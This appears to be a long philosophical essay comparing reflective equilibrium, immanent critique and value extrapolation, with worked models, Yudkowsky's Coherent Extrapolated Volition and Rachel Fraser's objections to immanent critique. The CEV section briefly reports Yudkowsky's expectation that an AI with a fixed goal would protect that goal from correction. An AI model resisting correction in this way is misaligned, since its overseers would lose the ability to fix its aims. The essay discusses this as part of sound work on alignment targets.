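The simple principle scores 1 for systematicity. The two-part principle scores 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980, where 1/7 is the number of extra principles divided by the number of sentences implied. Faithfulness is 1 in both cases, because she has not yet changed her mind about anything.

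| Weight of account | Weight of systematicity | Weight of faithfulness | Simple principle | Two-part principle | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.974 | 0.983 | Two-part principle, all four judgements kept |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.989 | 0.982 | Simple principle, inheriting the house now unfair |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.993 | 0.986 | Simple principle, inheriting the house still fair |

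Beisbart and colleagues use the weights in the top row for their own examples. In this case she adopts the simple principle only if systematicity has more than 2.8 times the weight of account. She then reverses her judgement about the house if account has more weight than faithfulness. Otherwise she keeps a judgement that contradicts her theory, and her position is stable but not an equilibrium under the model's definition.

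In the top row, her final position scores 0.989, but the simple principle without the judgement about the house would have scored 0.998. She never reaches the higher-scoring position because she still held that judgement when she chose her theory, and it counted against the simple principle. By the time she could have given the judgement up, her theory agreed with it. This is fairly unusual. When Beisbart and colleagues ran one of their examples from 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs ended at the best available position. But her case raises the question of whether she is justified because she followed the steps properly, or only if she reaches the best position. Beisbart and colleagues discuss this too, and lean towards the second answer.

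The method supplies the rule that Jaeggi's critic lacked. But the choice depends on the weights, and the four judgements don't determine how much weight the woman should give simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may set her own. If she may set her own, she can get any of the three results in the table.

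### Do people end up agreeing?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the same model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations, with two random starting points for each. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, in which the theory implies the agent's commitments and nothing else, and no other position scores higher. The result was unique in 10,440 of these. Agents agreed with each other much less often, since both had a unique result in 2,444 pairs and only 648 of those pairs shared the same one.

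Freivogel then looked for a weaker kind of agreement, in which two agents can combine their views without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent before the process to 31 per cent after it. Part of this rise probably comes from agents removing their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other, because a pair counts as incompatible if either agent's own views are inconsistent, as randomly chosen views often are.

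In another experiment, Freivogel started from every possible set of commitments in 30 structures. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they produced only 22 different results, so reflection rules out most positions. However, for every sentence in every structure, some equilibrium contained it and another contained its negation. Freivogel does not think this makes the method worthless, because real people who discover they disagree can keep revising, whereas the model's agents never meet. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) is less encouraging. In its model, which differs from Freivogel's, every agent reaches an equilibrium, but a community rarely settles on a small number of them.

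### The same case before an immanent critic

The woman who adopted the two-part principle has resolved the conflict among her beliefs, but an immanent critic would ask what in her society keeps producing it. Suppose the modest house is near a good school, and its value later pays for a year of unpaid training. Employers and universities can then ignore family and still choose mostly people whose parents owned houses. Even when everyone follows both halves of her principle, what people get still depends a good deal on the family they were born into.

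She may reply that she has rejected the simple principle and so no longer minds. The critic then has to find out why she objected to the nephew and the donor's son. If she thought that people born into other families deserved a fair chance, her rule about houses undermines the purpose of her rule about jobs. If she only disliked seeing incompetent people in good positions, the critic has not found a contradiction.

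The woman started revising because two of her beliefs conflicted, whereas the critic starts from the way a practice works and may find fault with it even when everyone's beliefs are consistent. Some philosophers have extended reflective equilibrium to include other people's opinions. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit, for example, revised their theory of disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. Such interviews give a philosopher better judgements to work with, but the method still tests a theory against what people believe.

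Wide equilibrium narrows the gap, because the woman's background theories can include sociology. If she learns how houses help families get school places, she has a reason to reopen the question. In principle she could take account of everything the critic discovers. But the method requires her to consider all relevant theories, which nobody can do, and gives no priority to the causes of a conflict. She can remove the conflict by making an exception for houses, without explaining why it arose.

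An unexplained conflict tends to recur. Next year she may have to decide about private tutoring, and the year after about parents who use friends to find jobs for their children. If she adds a clause for each, her theory becomes less systematic, and at some point the simple principle, or a new one, will look better. The method can therefore detect such a problem indirectly. An immanent critic with the right diagnosis would have found it sooner, but if the diagnosis were wrong, the critic might have persuaded her to give up a good exception.

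Wide equilibrium, as philosophers practise it, can reach new standards, since an argument against one principle often suggests another that nobody had considered. Immanent critics might claim that only they can do this, but that is true only in comparison with the formal model, in which every sentence is available from the start. The philosopher Michael DePaul even allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of her earlier moral beliefs. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from narrow to wide equilibrium to forestall the charge of conservatism, which immanent critics have also had to answer.

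### Coherent prejudice

A landowner might believe that good positions belong to people from good families. He approves of hiring the nephew and admitting the donor's son, and sees nothing wrong with inheriting the house or the fortune. One principle covers all four judgements, so he gets a perfect score in the model once he accepts what it implies. The woman cannot get a perfect score as long as all three weights are above zero, because no single principle available to her fits everything she believes.

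The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in her moral beliefs does not show that this confidence is justified, and that making the beliefs consistent may only produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) give an extreme case. Someone who is calm, informed and disinterested could still judge that morality requires killing people at random, and on the usual definition this would be a considered judgement.

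Peter Singer (2005) suspects that many more ordinary judgements have a disreputable origin. People tend to think it worse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him, even if both actions save the same number of lives. Singer thinks we evolved strong feelings about violence at close quarters long before anyone could kill by pulling a lever, and that this history has no moral significance.

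Defenders reply that these objections mainly damage narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, a person also considers Singer's theory, and if she finds it convincing, she can discount her feelings about the bridge. If the landowner thinks ability runs in good families, he has to consider evidence about how their children perform. But if he thinks rank is owed to birth whatever the children are like, that evidence does not contradict him.

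T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, offers a different reply. He says we can grant that someone has carried out the search conscientiously without conceding that he is justified in accepting the result. Scanlon advises us to compare that person's reasoning with our own, find where they diverge, and ask who made the better decision. This is sensible, but we will answer by our own judgements, which the landowner does not share, so our critique of him is external again.

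Singer also complains that wide equilibrium is close to vacuous, because its defenders respond to every criticism by adding it to the list of things to consider. Scanlon accepts much of this, but answers that the method still excludes the idea that any class of judgements can be declared justified, or thrown out, before the process begins. This gives the method some content, but it also prevents a defender from disqualifying the landowner's judgements in advance simply because they are prejudiced.

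An immanent critic can draw on evidence that a person comparing her beliefs may lack, because practices can go wrong in ways that nobody's beliefs predicted. If the landowner's well-born managers ruin the estate, he has a problem even though his views are coherent. The critic can also object, as Jaeggi would, if the landowner prevents himself from learning by dismissing every complaint from his tenants as insolence. But the losses show that his standard is flawed only if he expected good families to manage land well. If he would rather be poor than employ someone clever from an unknown family, the losses are a consequence he accepts for doing what he thinks is right.

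Rawls's conditions would exclude the landowner's judgements for the simpler reason that he gains from them. They would not exclude the judgements of a tenant who was taught the same beliefs from childhood and gains nothing from them. If the estate also runs smoothly and the tenants rarely complain, an immanent critic has little to base a criticism on either.

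## Value extrapolation: what one would want after ideal reflection

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or group would value after more knowledge, thought or experience. A tenant who learned from childhood to defer to good families, for example, might have coherent beliefs and gain nothing from them. He might still have believed something else if he had read more history, or had lived for a few years in a town where nobody asked about his parents. A critic can therefore ask what he would think under better conditions. Like immanent critique, this approach starts from people's own values and lets them change. But the change is hypothetical, so the critic judges the tenant's present values by conclusions he may never reach.

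### Ideal advisors

Moral philosophers first used the idea to define what is good for a person. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered whether someone's good might be whatever she would want if she foresaw the consequences of all her options. Richard Brandt, who feared that reflective equilibrium might produce only a coherent fiction, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive the fullest criticism by facts and logic.

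Such a definition goes wrong if it relies simply on what a fully informed person wants. A woman lost in a strange city needs a map, but if she knew everything she would have no use for one. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the procedure with which the American philosopher Peter Railton tried to avoid it in "Moral Realism" (1986). Railton imagines that an actual person, A, acquires complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings and never errs in choosing means to her ends. He then asks what this improved person, A+, would want A to want if she were in A's position. If A is the lost woman, A+ would want her to look for a map even though A+ doesn't need one.

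Railton's example is a homesick traveller called Lonnie, who feels unwell and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to want clear liquids instead. Lonnie's goal of feeling better stays the same, so Lonnie-Plus corrects only his means. Knowing more could also change a person's final goals. A man who has never wanted children might want them for their own sake once he knew vividly what raising a child was like. The theory allows for this, but the only reason it gives to prefer the new goals is that he would have them if he knew more.

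Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), applied the idea to reasons for action. On his view, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. Full rationality requires true beliefs and a more unified set of desires, which she reaches by adjusting them to one another, much as in reflective equilibrium. Smith adds that all fully rational people would want the same things for people in the same circumstances. If they would not, he thinks, there are no reasons of this kind. His theory therefore gives grounds to reject the landowner's belief in rank only if the landowner would give it up under ideal conditions, and nobody has shown that this would happen.

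Connie Rosati later named such views ideal-advisor theories. However, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that an account of welfare does not need idealisation.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), who worked on the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, applied a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to the question of what an AI far more capable than any person should aim at. He distrusted short lists of moral principles because their author would probably get some of them wrong, and he expected a machine with a fixed goal to protect that goal from correction. He proposed that the AI should start by acting on what humanity would want under better conditions.

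Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Fred has decided on A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is for box B, where the diamond is. Yudkowsky describes humanity's volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster would improve reasoning, for example by letting someone see a simple plan that would otherwise have taken another week to find. The third condition concerns desires that people reject in themselves. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and the plan would horrify him if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not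 part of Fred's volition. The last condition reflects the fact that people form their values in company, so predicting what each would conclude in isolation would be a poor guide.

The case of Steve comes closest to immanent critique because Fred's own standard condemns his plan. His hatred is also his own, but Yudkowsky sides with the standard because Fred wishes to become someone who hates nobody. This gives Fred's wishes about his desires priority over the desires themselves.

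"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also discounts a volition for spread (how unpredictable it is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the present person). He wants less agreement for a veto than for a positive instruction. If people living now, extrapolated very far, would probably prize cheesecake for reasons they cannot understand today, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it, but a poor reason to make them eat it now.

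Yudkowsky accepts that humanity's extrapolated wishes may not cohere, in which case the AI should stop rather than force an answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated aims.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee a decent outcome. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 per cent of people remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to disenfranchise the rest. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. At most, he allows a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

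*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want is still the only test of correctness. It recommends a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that people need these to achieve almost any goal. But *Position* would forbid kindly deception even where, as it concedes, an idealised humanity might approve of it. In such cases the honesty rule is an external standard and needs its own defence.

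### Concepts that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, uses "value extrapolation" in a narrower sense. He asks how to extend a value to situations where the concepts that define it no longer work. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and the patient could be walking the next day. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

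Armstrong calls this "model splintering". In the 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he compares it to physicists giving up the ether, the substance they had thought filled space. They had to extend the earlier results that relied on it into a new framework rather than throw them all away. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending concepts in the same way, preserving as much of their meaning as possible.

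This does not settle which part of the meaning to preserve. Those who adopted brain death as the standard mostly thought that death mattered as the permanent loss of the person. Some religious authorities hold that a person lives as long as his heart beats, and still reject the change. Honneth's example of housework is similar, because people had to decide whether they valued achievement itself or the paid work they had taken as a sign of it.

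Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a stranger case. An AI that runs a company uses it to make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company closes, but its shareholders own the only bears in existence and gain status from them. Few people have a settled opinion about this. They might compare the bears to pets or to servants, and Armstrong says their judgment may depend largely on which comparison they think of first. He is somewhat reassured that people seldom reach disastrous conclusions about new cases, and he wants AI systems to learn to extrapolate as people do.

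### When the order of reflection matters

A small calculation shows how two equally thorough reflections can end in different places. Suppose a woman gives loyalty a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. She hears an argument that loyalty is only favouritism towards people one happened to meet, which halves the weight's current value. She also falls ill and her friends look after her for months, which moves the weight halfway from its current value to 1.

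| Order | At the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, then experience | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Experience, then argument | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The gap of 0.25 does not depend on her first opinion. If she starts with a weight of *w*, she ends with *w*/4 + 1/2 when the argument comes first and *w*/4 + 1/4 when the experience does. More reflection of the same kind doesn't remove the effect of order either. Whatever her starting weight, her weight at the end of each round approaches 2/3 if she keeps repeating the argument and then the experience, and 1/3 if she repeats them in the other order.

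If the argument always subtracted a fixed amount and the experience always added a fixed amount, their order would not matter, so we need psychology to find out how often it matters for real people as it does for her. One could average the two results to get 0.5, but someone who thinks the argument should come last, because illness makes people sentimental, will prefer 0.375. Yudkowsky would count the difference between the results as spread and have the AI leave such questions open.

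### Can one advisor compare every life?

Railton's A+ has to know what each possible life would be like for A. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could know this from a single point of view. Some Amish people know little about other ways of life, and that ignorance is part of what their life is like, so an advisor who knows all the alternatives cannot experience it as they do. She might live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and remember them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that she could then compare them accurately.

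Rosati added in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. Years in a monastery might be dull for a restless man and rich for a contemplative one, and an advisor cannot have both temperaments while she compares the two experiences. If she changes her character to suit each life, it is also unclear why the person she advises should care about her conclusion.

Defenders of the ideal advisor can stop requiring her to have complete information. Lonnie's advisor needs to know about dehydration, but not about the Amish. People can reasonably trust a better-informed version of themselves on one decision without assuming that anyone could rank every possible life. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggest replacing the single advisor with several simulated versions of the person that have developed along different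 paths and that vote and trade with one another. No version then has to compare every life, but someone has to decide which versions get a vote and by what rules.

A comment on the same essay points out that ideal-advisor theories define what is good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a workable way to approximate it. The impossibility of a perfect advisor therefore damages Railton's position more than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky can accept a rough answer. But he still has to say what that answer approximates, particularly when reflecting in a different order gives a different result.

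### Choosing the ideal takes values

Even if a perfect advisor were possible, there could be many of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. If his ideal self must know everything, it must know the novel. The altruist may see reading it as a kind of brainwashing, although he knows that he would see it as enlightenment afterwards.

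Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right idealisation. The first is to choose one without consulting the altruist's attitudes, for instance by insisting on full information. But he cannot resolve a conflict between two things he values for their own sake just by knowing the facts, and adding conditions such as calm or empathy requires a judgement that these are better than their opposites. The second is to use his present views about how he ought to reflect. Those views may conflict, and if they settle the matter, they are exempt from the criticism that the rest of his values must face. The third is to choose the procedure he would approve of after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass, since a brainwashed man may well approve of his brainwashing.

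This difficulty doesn't arise with Fred's boxes, because he already wants the diamond and would learn where it is under any sensible idealisation. In cases like the altruist's, reflection changes the final goal itself, so that goal can't serve as a fixed point.

One reply is that different procedures may give largely the same results. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible ideal version of himself would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can call that goal a mistake even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. Like the modest version of determinate negation, this rules out some options without selecting one. Where ideal selves disagree, Carlsmith suggests that people treat them as imagined advisers and take responsibility for deciding which to follow. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that the advisers' verdict settles what is good.

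### Hegel's charge of circularity

Hegel objected to contract theories because nobody can tell which hypothetical situation counts without already knowing which norms are right. Fraser takes this objection from the critical theorist Seyla Benhabib. Applying it to value extrapolation is an inference, but it seems fair, because an extrapolator also gives authority to what people would decide in hypothetical conditions. Yudkowsky has to explain why he asks what people would want if they knew more, rather than if they were more pious or more afraid of death.

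He answers part of the charge in advance. He agrees that one cannot define wisdom as whatever one would call wisdom if one were wiser. But one can ask what a person would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. One can then put the same question to the wiser person her answer describes, and repeat this until the answers stop changing. The procedure is not circular, because each round uses only what the previous one supplied.

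The result still depends on where the procedure starts. Knowledge and speed look like neutral starting points because they help with almost any goal, though the altruist has reason to avoid some knowledge. Yudkowsky admits that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up with "a Nice Place to Live". But people need a standard to decide whether a place is nice, and the procedure was supposed to determine which standards they would hold.

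An extrapolator could reply that people already know a little about which norms are right, enough to ignore what they would want if drunk or terrified. They could use this knowledge to choose the conditions for reflection, then use the results to improve that knowledge. This makes the circle less vicious, but the tenant would start with his belief in good families and might choose conditions that preserve it.

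### A predicted end point and an actual process

An extrapolator can use the same sociology as an immanent critic. He would ask what the members of the meritocratic society would want if they knew how successful parents pass on their advantages. But the critic thinks a new ideal is justified because it solves a problem that the old one created, while the extrapolator thinks it is enough that people would choose it if they knew more.

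Prediction has a clear advantage over Jaeggi's approach, in which the critic has to wait for a crisis or a blockage to appear. Yudkowsky hopes prediction would show us now which of our ordinary practices later generations will see as we see slavery.

But an AI can act on a prediction without teaching people anything. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out philosophies of their own. For the same reason, he would limit it to something like emergency help. On Jaeggi's view, a society gets out of a crisis by learning what was wrong with its norms. If an AI quietly repaired the institutions of the work society, fewer people might be poor, but others could still believe that the unemployed had not been trying.

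Some recent writers on AI reject the hypothetical end point. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises Yudkowsky for assuming that an idealised state reflects people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point, and allows for many actors with different goals. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would converge, but they don't show that present preferences, such as the tenant's deference, deserve more trust.

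Extrapolators, like immanent critics, can let their procedure change. Yudkowsky intends his first procedure to find out what procedure people would want and then replace itself with that one, which perhaps would not extrapolate anything. He even demoted his own rules about coherence before he finished the essay, because people might be unable to remove a rule requiring compromise if they first had to compromise on removing it. But any replacement has to pass the first procedure's test, so an error that the first procedure cannot detect may survive every revision. When an actual practice fails in ways that no procedure allowed for, the people it harms can say so.

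Actual history, however, happens only once, so a society encounters arguments and experiences in a single order, as the woman who thought about loyalty did. An immanent critic who shows that each new standard solved a problem with the previous one hasn't shown that a different order would have led to the same standard. An extrapolator can at least try to compare several orders. Where they lead to different results, Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait for people to decide. He adds that if the only method people know is to ask what their volition is, they cannot use it to decide.

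## Do one's own standards give one reason to follow them?

Immanent critics, extrapolators and people seeking reflective equilibrium all begin with standards that somebody already accepts. They disagree about how to improve on those standards, but they all assume that the standards have some authority. A woman in the work society might ask why. Even if a critic is right that her society cannot keep its promise of a place for everyone willing to work, she can ask whether he has given her a reason to change anything.

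Rachel Fraser argues that immanent critics cannot show that a society's own standards give anyone a reason to follow them. In her view, these critics want to show that the world ought to be different, not merely that some norm is a product of history or serves an elite. They also want to reach such verdicts about whole societies, and to do so without external standards, so their account of why a principle binds a society must rest partly on that society's own history. She thinks they cannot achieve all three aims. She argues first that a contradiction in a society is a fault only if the society is an agent, and second that, whatever a society is, the bare fact that people accept a standard or live under it gives nobody a real reason to follow it.

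### Can a society be incoherent?

A self-undermining norm is clearly a problem for a person. Rachel Fraser imagines a man who resolves to update his beliefs by conditionalisation, a rule from probability theory for adjusting one's confidence to new evidence. The resolution makes him so nervous that he can no longer conditionalise. By adopting this end, he has damaged his ability to reach it, which is irrational unless he accepts the damage for the sake of some other end.

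To say the same of a society, a critic has to assume that it has ends. A person who adopts a norm usually does so because he aims to satisfy it, but a society can come to be governed by a norm without aiming at anything. It doesn't help to stipulate that a society "aims" at whatever it produces when it is working normally, because a society could then undermine its own aims without being incoherent. A car engine normally produces heat, and a well-designed car has a cooling system that removes some of it. The definition also conflicts with the critic's own example. He says that the work society excludes people when it is working normally, so by this definition it never aimed to include them.

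Even if a society has aims, it may not be required to be coherent. Rachel Fraser argues for this with two cases from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In the first, a government asks a panel of three experts whether carbon emissions exceed a certain threshold, whether emissions above it would warm the planet by at least 1.5 °C within three decades, and whether that much warming will occur. The panel settles each question by majority vote.

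| | Emissions exceed the threshold | If they do, the planet will warm by 1.5 °C | The planet will warm by 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Rachel Fraser compares two cases. In the first, each expert on a panel is consistent, but the panel, by majority, accepts two claims and denies what follows from them. Her intuition is that the panel ought not to hold this combination of beliefs. In the second, a pollster puts the same questions to members of the public and gets the same inconsistent majorities, but she thinks nobody has gone wrong. She attributes the difference to the experts' commitment to a shared project, which plausibly makes them a group agent, while the people polled share no project. She concludes that only agents have to be coherent, and that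 a capitalist society is more like an ecosystem than like a panel or a club.

The two cases don't quite establish this. Three voters might face three binding referendums, on cutting taxes, raising spending and banning borrowing. One voter wants the tax cut and the spending, paid for by borrowing. Another wants the tax cut and the ban, with no new spending. The third wants the spending and the ban, with no tax cut. Each has a workable plan, but every measure passes by two votes to one, and no government can carry out all three. These voters have no more of a shared project than the people in the poll, but this inconsistency matters because somebody has to act on the result.

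People also have to act on their society's norms. Someone who must work to live but cannot find work is in trouble whether or not his society is an agent. This helps the immanent critic, but he also needs the principle that a society should not demand of people what it prevents them from doing. Rachel Fraser considers two principles of this kind, that societies should be stable and that they should not raise expectations they cannot meet. Violating such a principle counts against a society only if the principle has authority, and the critic must then explain where that authority comes from without using external standards, as he promised. In Fraser's view, Adorno does not avoid this problem by refusing to derive a general principle from particular cases of suffering, because a judgement about a single case needs authority too.

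She also answers two attempts to connect societies with agents. One is that citizens absorb their society's norms, so a contradictory society has incoherent citizens. She replies that the panel shows a group can be inconsistent when none of its members is, and that both Hegel and Marx thought social systems operate without people being aware of it. The other is that we have to treat society as an agent in order to hold it responsible for things like climate change. She replies with the example of a remote mountain whose paths are wearing away. The climbers hardly ever meet and each does negligible damage, so they are responsible collectively, but that does not make them an agent.

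Rachel Fraser admits she has no decisive proof that societies are not agents. But a critic who says they are is committed to something like Hegel's belief that social life has a kind of mind beyond the minds of individuals. The critic can then persuade only people who share that belief, which is awkward for a tradition whose critics want to move the people they address.

### Capital and care

One can test this argument on a claim by the American critical theorist Nancy Fraser. As Rachel Fraser reports it, every capitalist society depends on social reproduction, the mostly unpaid work of bearing and raising children, keeping households going and caring for people. Without it there would be no workers. But capitalism is also geared to unlimited accumulation, which tends to wear down the care that accumulation depends on. Nancy Fraser holds that the fault is structural and that adjusting policy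 will therefore not fix it.

To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 firms can make an extra £5 million by lengthening its working hours. Each firm that does so also costs the economy £10 million in the long run, because tired parents have fewer children and less time for them. The cost falls equally on all the firms, so each firm bears only £100,000 of the damage it does. Whatever the others decide, it gains £4.9 million by lengthening its hours. But if all 100 do so, each gains £5 million and loses £10 million.

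By following the norm of accumulation, the firms have accumulated less, so the norm undermines itself. Yet no firm has been incoherent, since each did what was best for it. They are in the same position as the climbers on the mountain. So Rachel Fraser is right that a critic cannot accuse capitalism of irrationality as one might accuse a person. A critic could accuse a government, which is much more like an agent. A cabinet that pursues growth while cutting the nurseries and parental leave that growth depends on is making the nervous man's mistake. But the cabinet could correct this by changing its policy, and Nancy Fraser thinks changing policy is not enough.

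The figures also raise a doubt about whether the contradiction is what makes the situation bad. If the firms could replace the missing workers with machines, accumulation could continue and the contradiction would disappear, but parents might be as exhausted as before. Someone troubled by Nancy Fraser's argument would probably still be troubled, because the norm of accumulation was never what made exhaustion bad. Her diagnosis is still useful in the original case, since it explains why the exhaustion keeps returning and why no single firm can end it.

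### Odd socks

If a society cannot be at fault for its contradictions, a critic might instead address its members and tell them they are failing to meet a standard they accept. Stahl relies on a similar idea when he says that anyone committed to a standard has at least a prima facie reason to conform to it, meaning a reason that counts unless something outweighs it.

Rachel Fraser objects that some communities are committed to punishing women who have sex before marriage, and that it is unappealing to say they have any reason to do so. Stahl discusses a similar case, a community that professes equality but discriminates. He says its members have only "a very weak reason" to endorse their actual norm, and that moral reasons outweigh it. Fraser replies that the immanent critic hoped to do without moral reasons, and that if they decide every hard case, immanent critique is only a "sidekick"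 to ordinary moral philosophy.

Rachel Fraser also denies that endorsing a standard gives one even a weak reason to follow it. Suppose a woman endorses, for no reason, the standard that one should never wear matching socks, and then absent-mindedly puts on a matching pair. Fraser says that when the woman notices, she has no reason to take them off. On her view, the woman has a reason only to avoid the combination of endorsing the standard and breaking it.

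| | Wears odd socks | Wears matching socks |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the standard | Coherent | Incoherent |
| Does not endorse it | Coherent | Coherent |

Coherence rules out one of the four boxes, the one the woman is in. She can leave it by changing her socks or by dropping the standard. Coherence requires *O*(if *E*, then *S*), where *E* means "she endorses the standard", *S* means "she satisfies it" and *O* means "it ought to be that". From this and the fact that she endorses the standard, one cannot infer *O*(*S*), that she ought to satisfy it. One would also need *O*(*E*), that she *ought* to endorse it.

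She cannot get *O*(*E*) from *E* either. Otherwise she could reason that she ought to wear odd socks, that she is more likely to do so if she keeps endorsing the standard, and that she therefore has a reason to keep endorsing it. A person could justify any standard she happened to pick up this way. Stahl says that a community that neither follows nor avows its hidden norm has a reason to change both its beliefs and its practice. Rachel Fraser quotes only what he says about practice, but his full claim does not help him. Both changes bring the community into line with the norm, and the community would become just as coherent if it stopped enforcing the norm.

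Being unable to give up a standard does not give someone a reason to follow it, even if people cannot drop their deepest standards as easily as trivial ones. Suppose a woman has always thought idleness shameful and cannot stop thinking so. Working is then her only way out of incoherence, but it does not follow that she ought to work. Similarly, a man who cannot shake off the belief that unchaste women deserve punishment does not thereby have a reason to punish them. If the woman's shame makes her miserable, her misery could be a reason to work, but that reason would not come from her standard.

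A better answer is that societies seldom adopt norms for no reason. Rachel Fraser says that this only moves the question to the authority of those reasons. She is right, but the practice can still matter. British drivers have a reason to keep left because other drivers there do, and because collisions kill people. In France, the same concern for life gives them a reason to keep right. The custom settles which side they should drive on, but it does not explain why deaths matter. Some of the norms Stahl describes may work similarly. The factory workers who protect a sick colleague can rely on one another only because they share a rule, so the rule gives each of them reasons she would not have elsewhere. The rule gives them these reasons because it serves something worth protecting, which a rule of punishing unchaste women does not.

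### Norms that come with a practice

A critic might look for norms that people can't dismiss in this way. A norm is constitutive of a practice if being subject to it is part of what it is to engage in the practice. Chess players, for example, must try to checkmate the opposing king, and someone not subject to that norm isn't playing chess. Politeness to one's opponent, by contrast, is optional. People can break a constitutive norm and still take part in the practice. For instance, liars still make assertions, even if an assertion is supposed to express knowledge.

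Such norms seem to have a special authority. David Enoch, drawing on the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, gives the example of a woman building a house. If giving shelter is part of what a house is for, she cannot sensibly ask why she should care that hers will leak. An immanent critic could hope to show that stability, or a place for every member, is similarly part of what a society is. The norm would then bind a society because of what a society is, and the critic would not need to appeal to a timeless moral law.

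Rachel Fraser uses an objection from Enoch against this hope. Suppose someone finds himself playing chess but has no reason to play it rather than "shmess", a game with the same rules except that each player tries to *get* checkmated. If he tries to lose his king, he is playing chess badly, but he has done nothing wrong. Likewise, a buyer who wants a toaster as a paperweight can reasonably ignore how well it toasts. A constitutive norm matters only to someone who has a reason to take part in the practice, and the norm does not supply that reason.

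Enoch first raised this objection against philosophers, Korsgaard among them, who derive morality from what it is to be an agent. He asked why one should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but not subject to the same norms. Rachel Fraser similarly asks why something should be a society rather than a "shmociety", which is just like a society except that it need not be stable. If the reason for being a society is itself a constitutive norm of societies, one can ask the same question about that norm, and if it is not, its authority comes from outside those norms. The objection also strengthens her first argument, because even if societies were agents, they might have no reason to care about coherence.

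Rachel Fraser considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that people can stop playing chess but cannot opt out of social life. Jaeggi observes that we occupy many social roles whether we like it or not. Fraser replies that being unable to leave a practice does not give its norms authority. Her example is the Handmaids in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, whose role requires them to submit to sex with their masters. A woman trapped in that role might be prudent to submit, but she would do no wrong by resisting.

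The other option is to say that some constitutive norms really bind people. Perhaps friendship includes the norm that people ought to have friends, and so itself gives them a reason to take part. But the Handmaid's norms are constitutive too, so the critic has to explain how she knows which ones bind. Immanent critics call moral realists dogmatic for failing to answer this kind of question. Also, if people ought to have friends, so should a hermit, who takes no part in the practice. The norm's authority then doesn't depend on the practice, which makes the norm external by the critic's own test.

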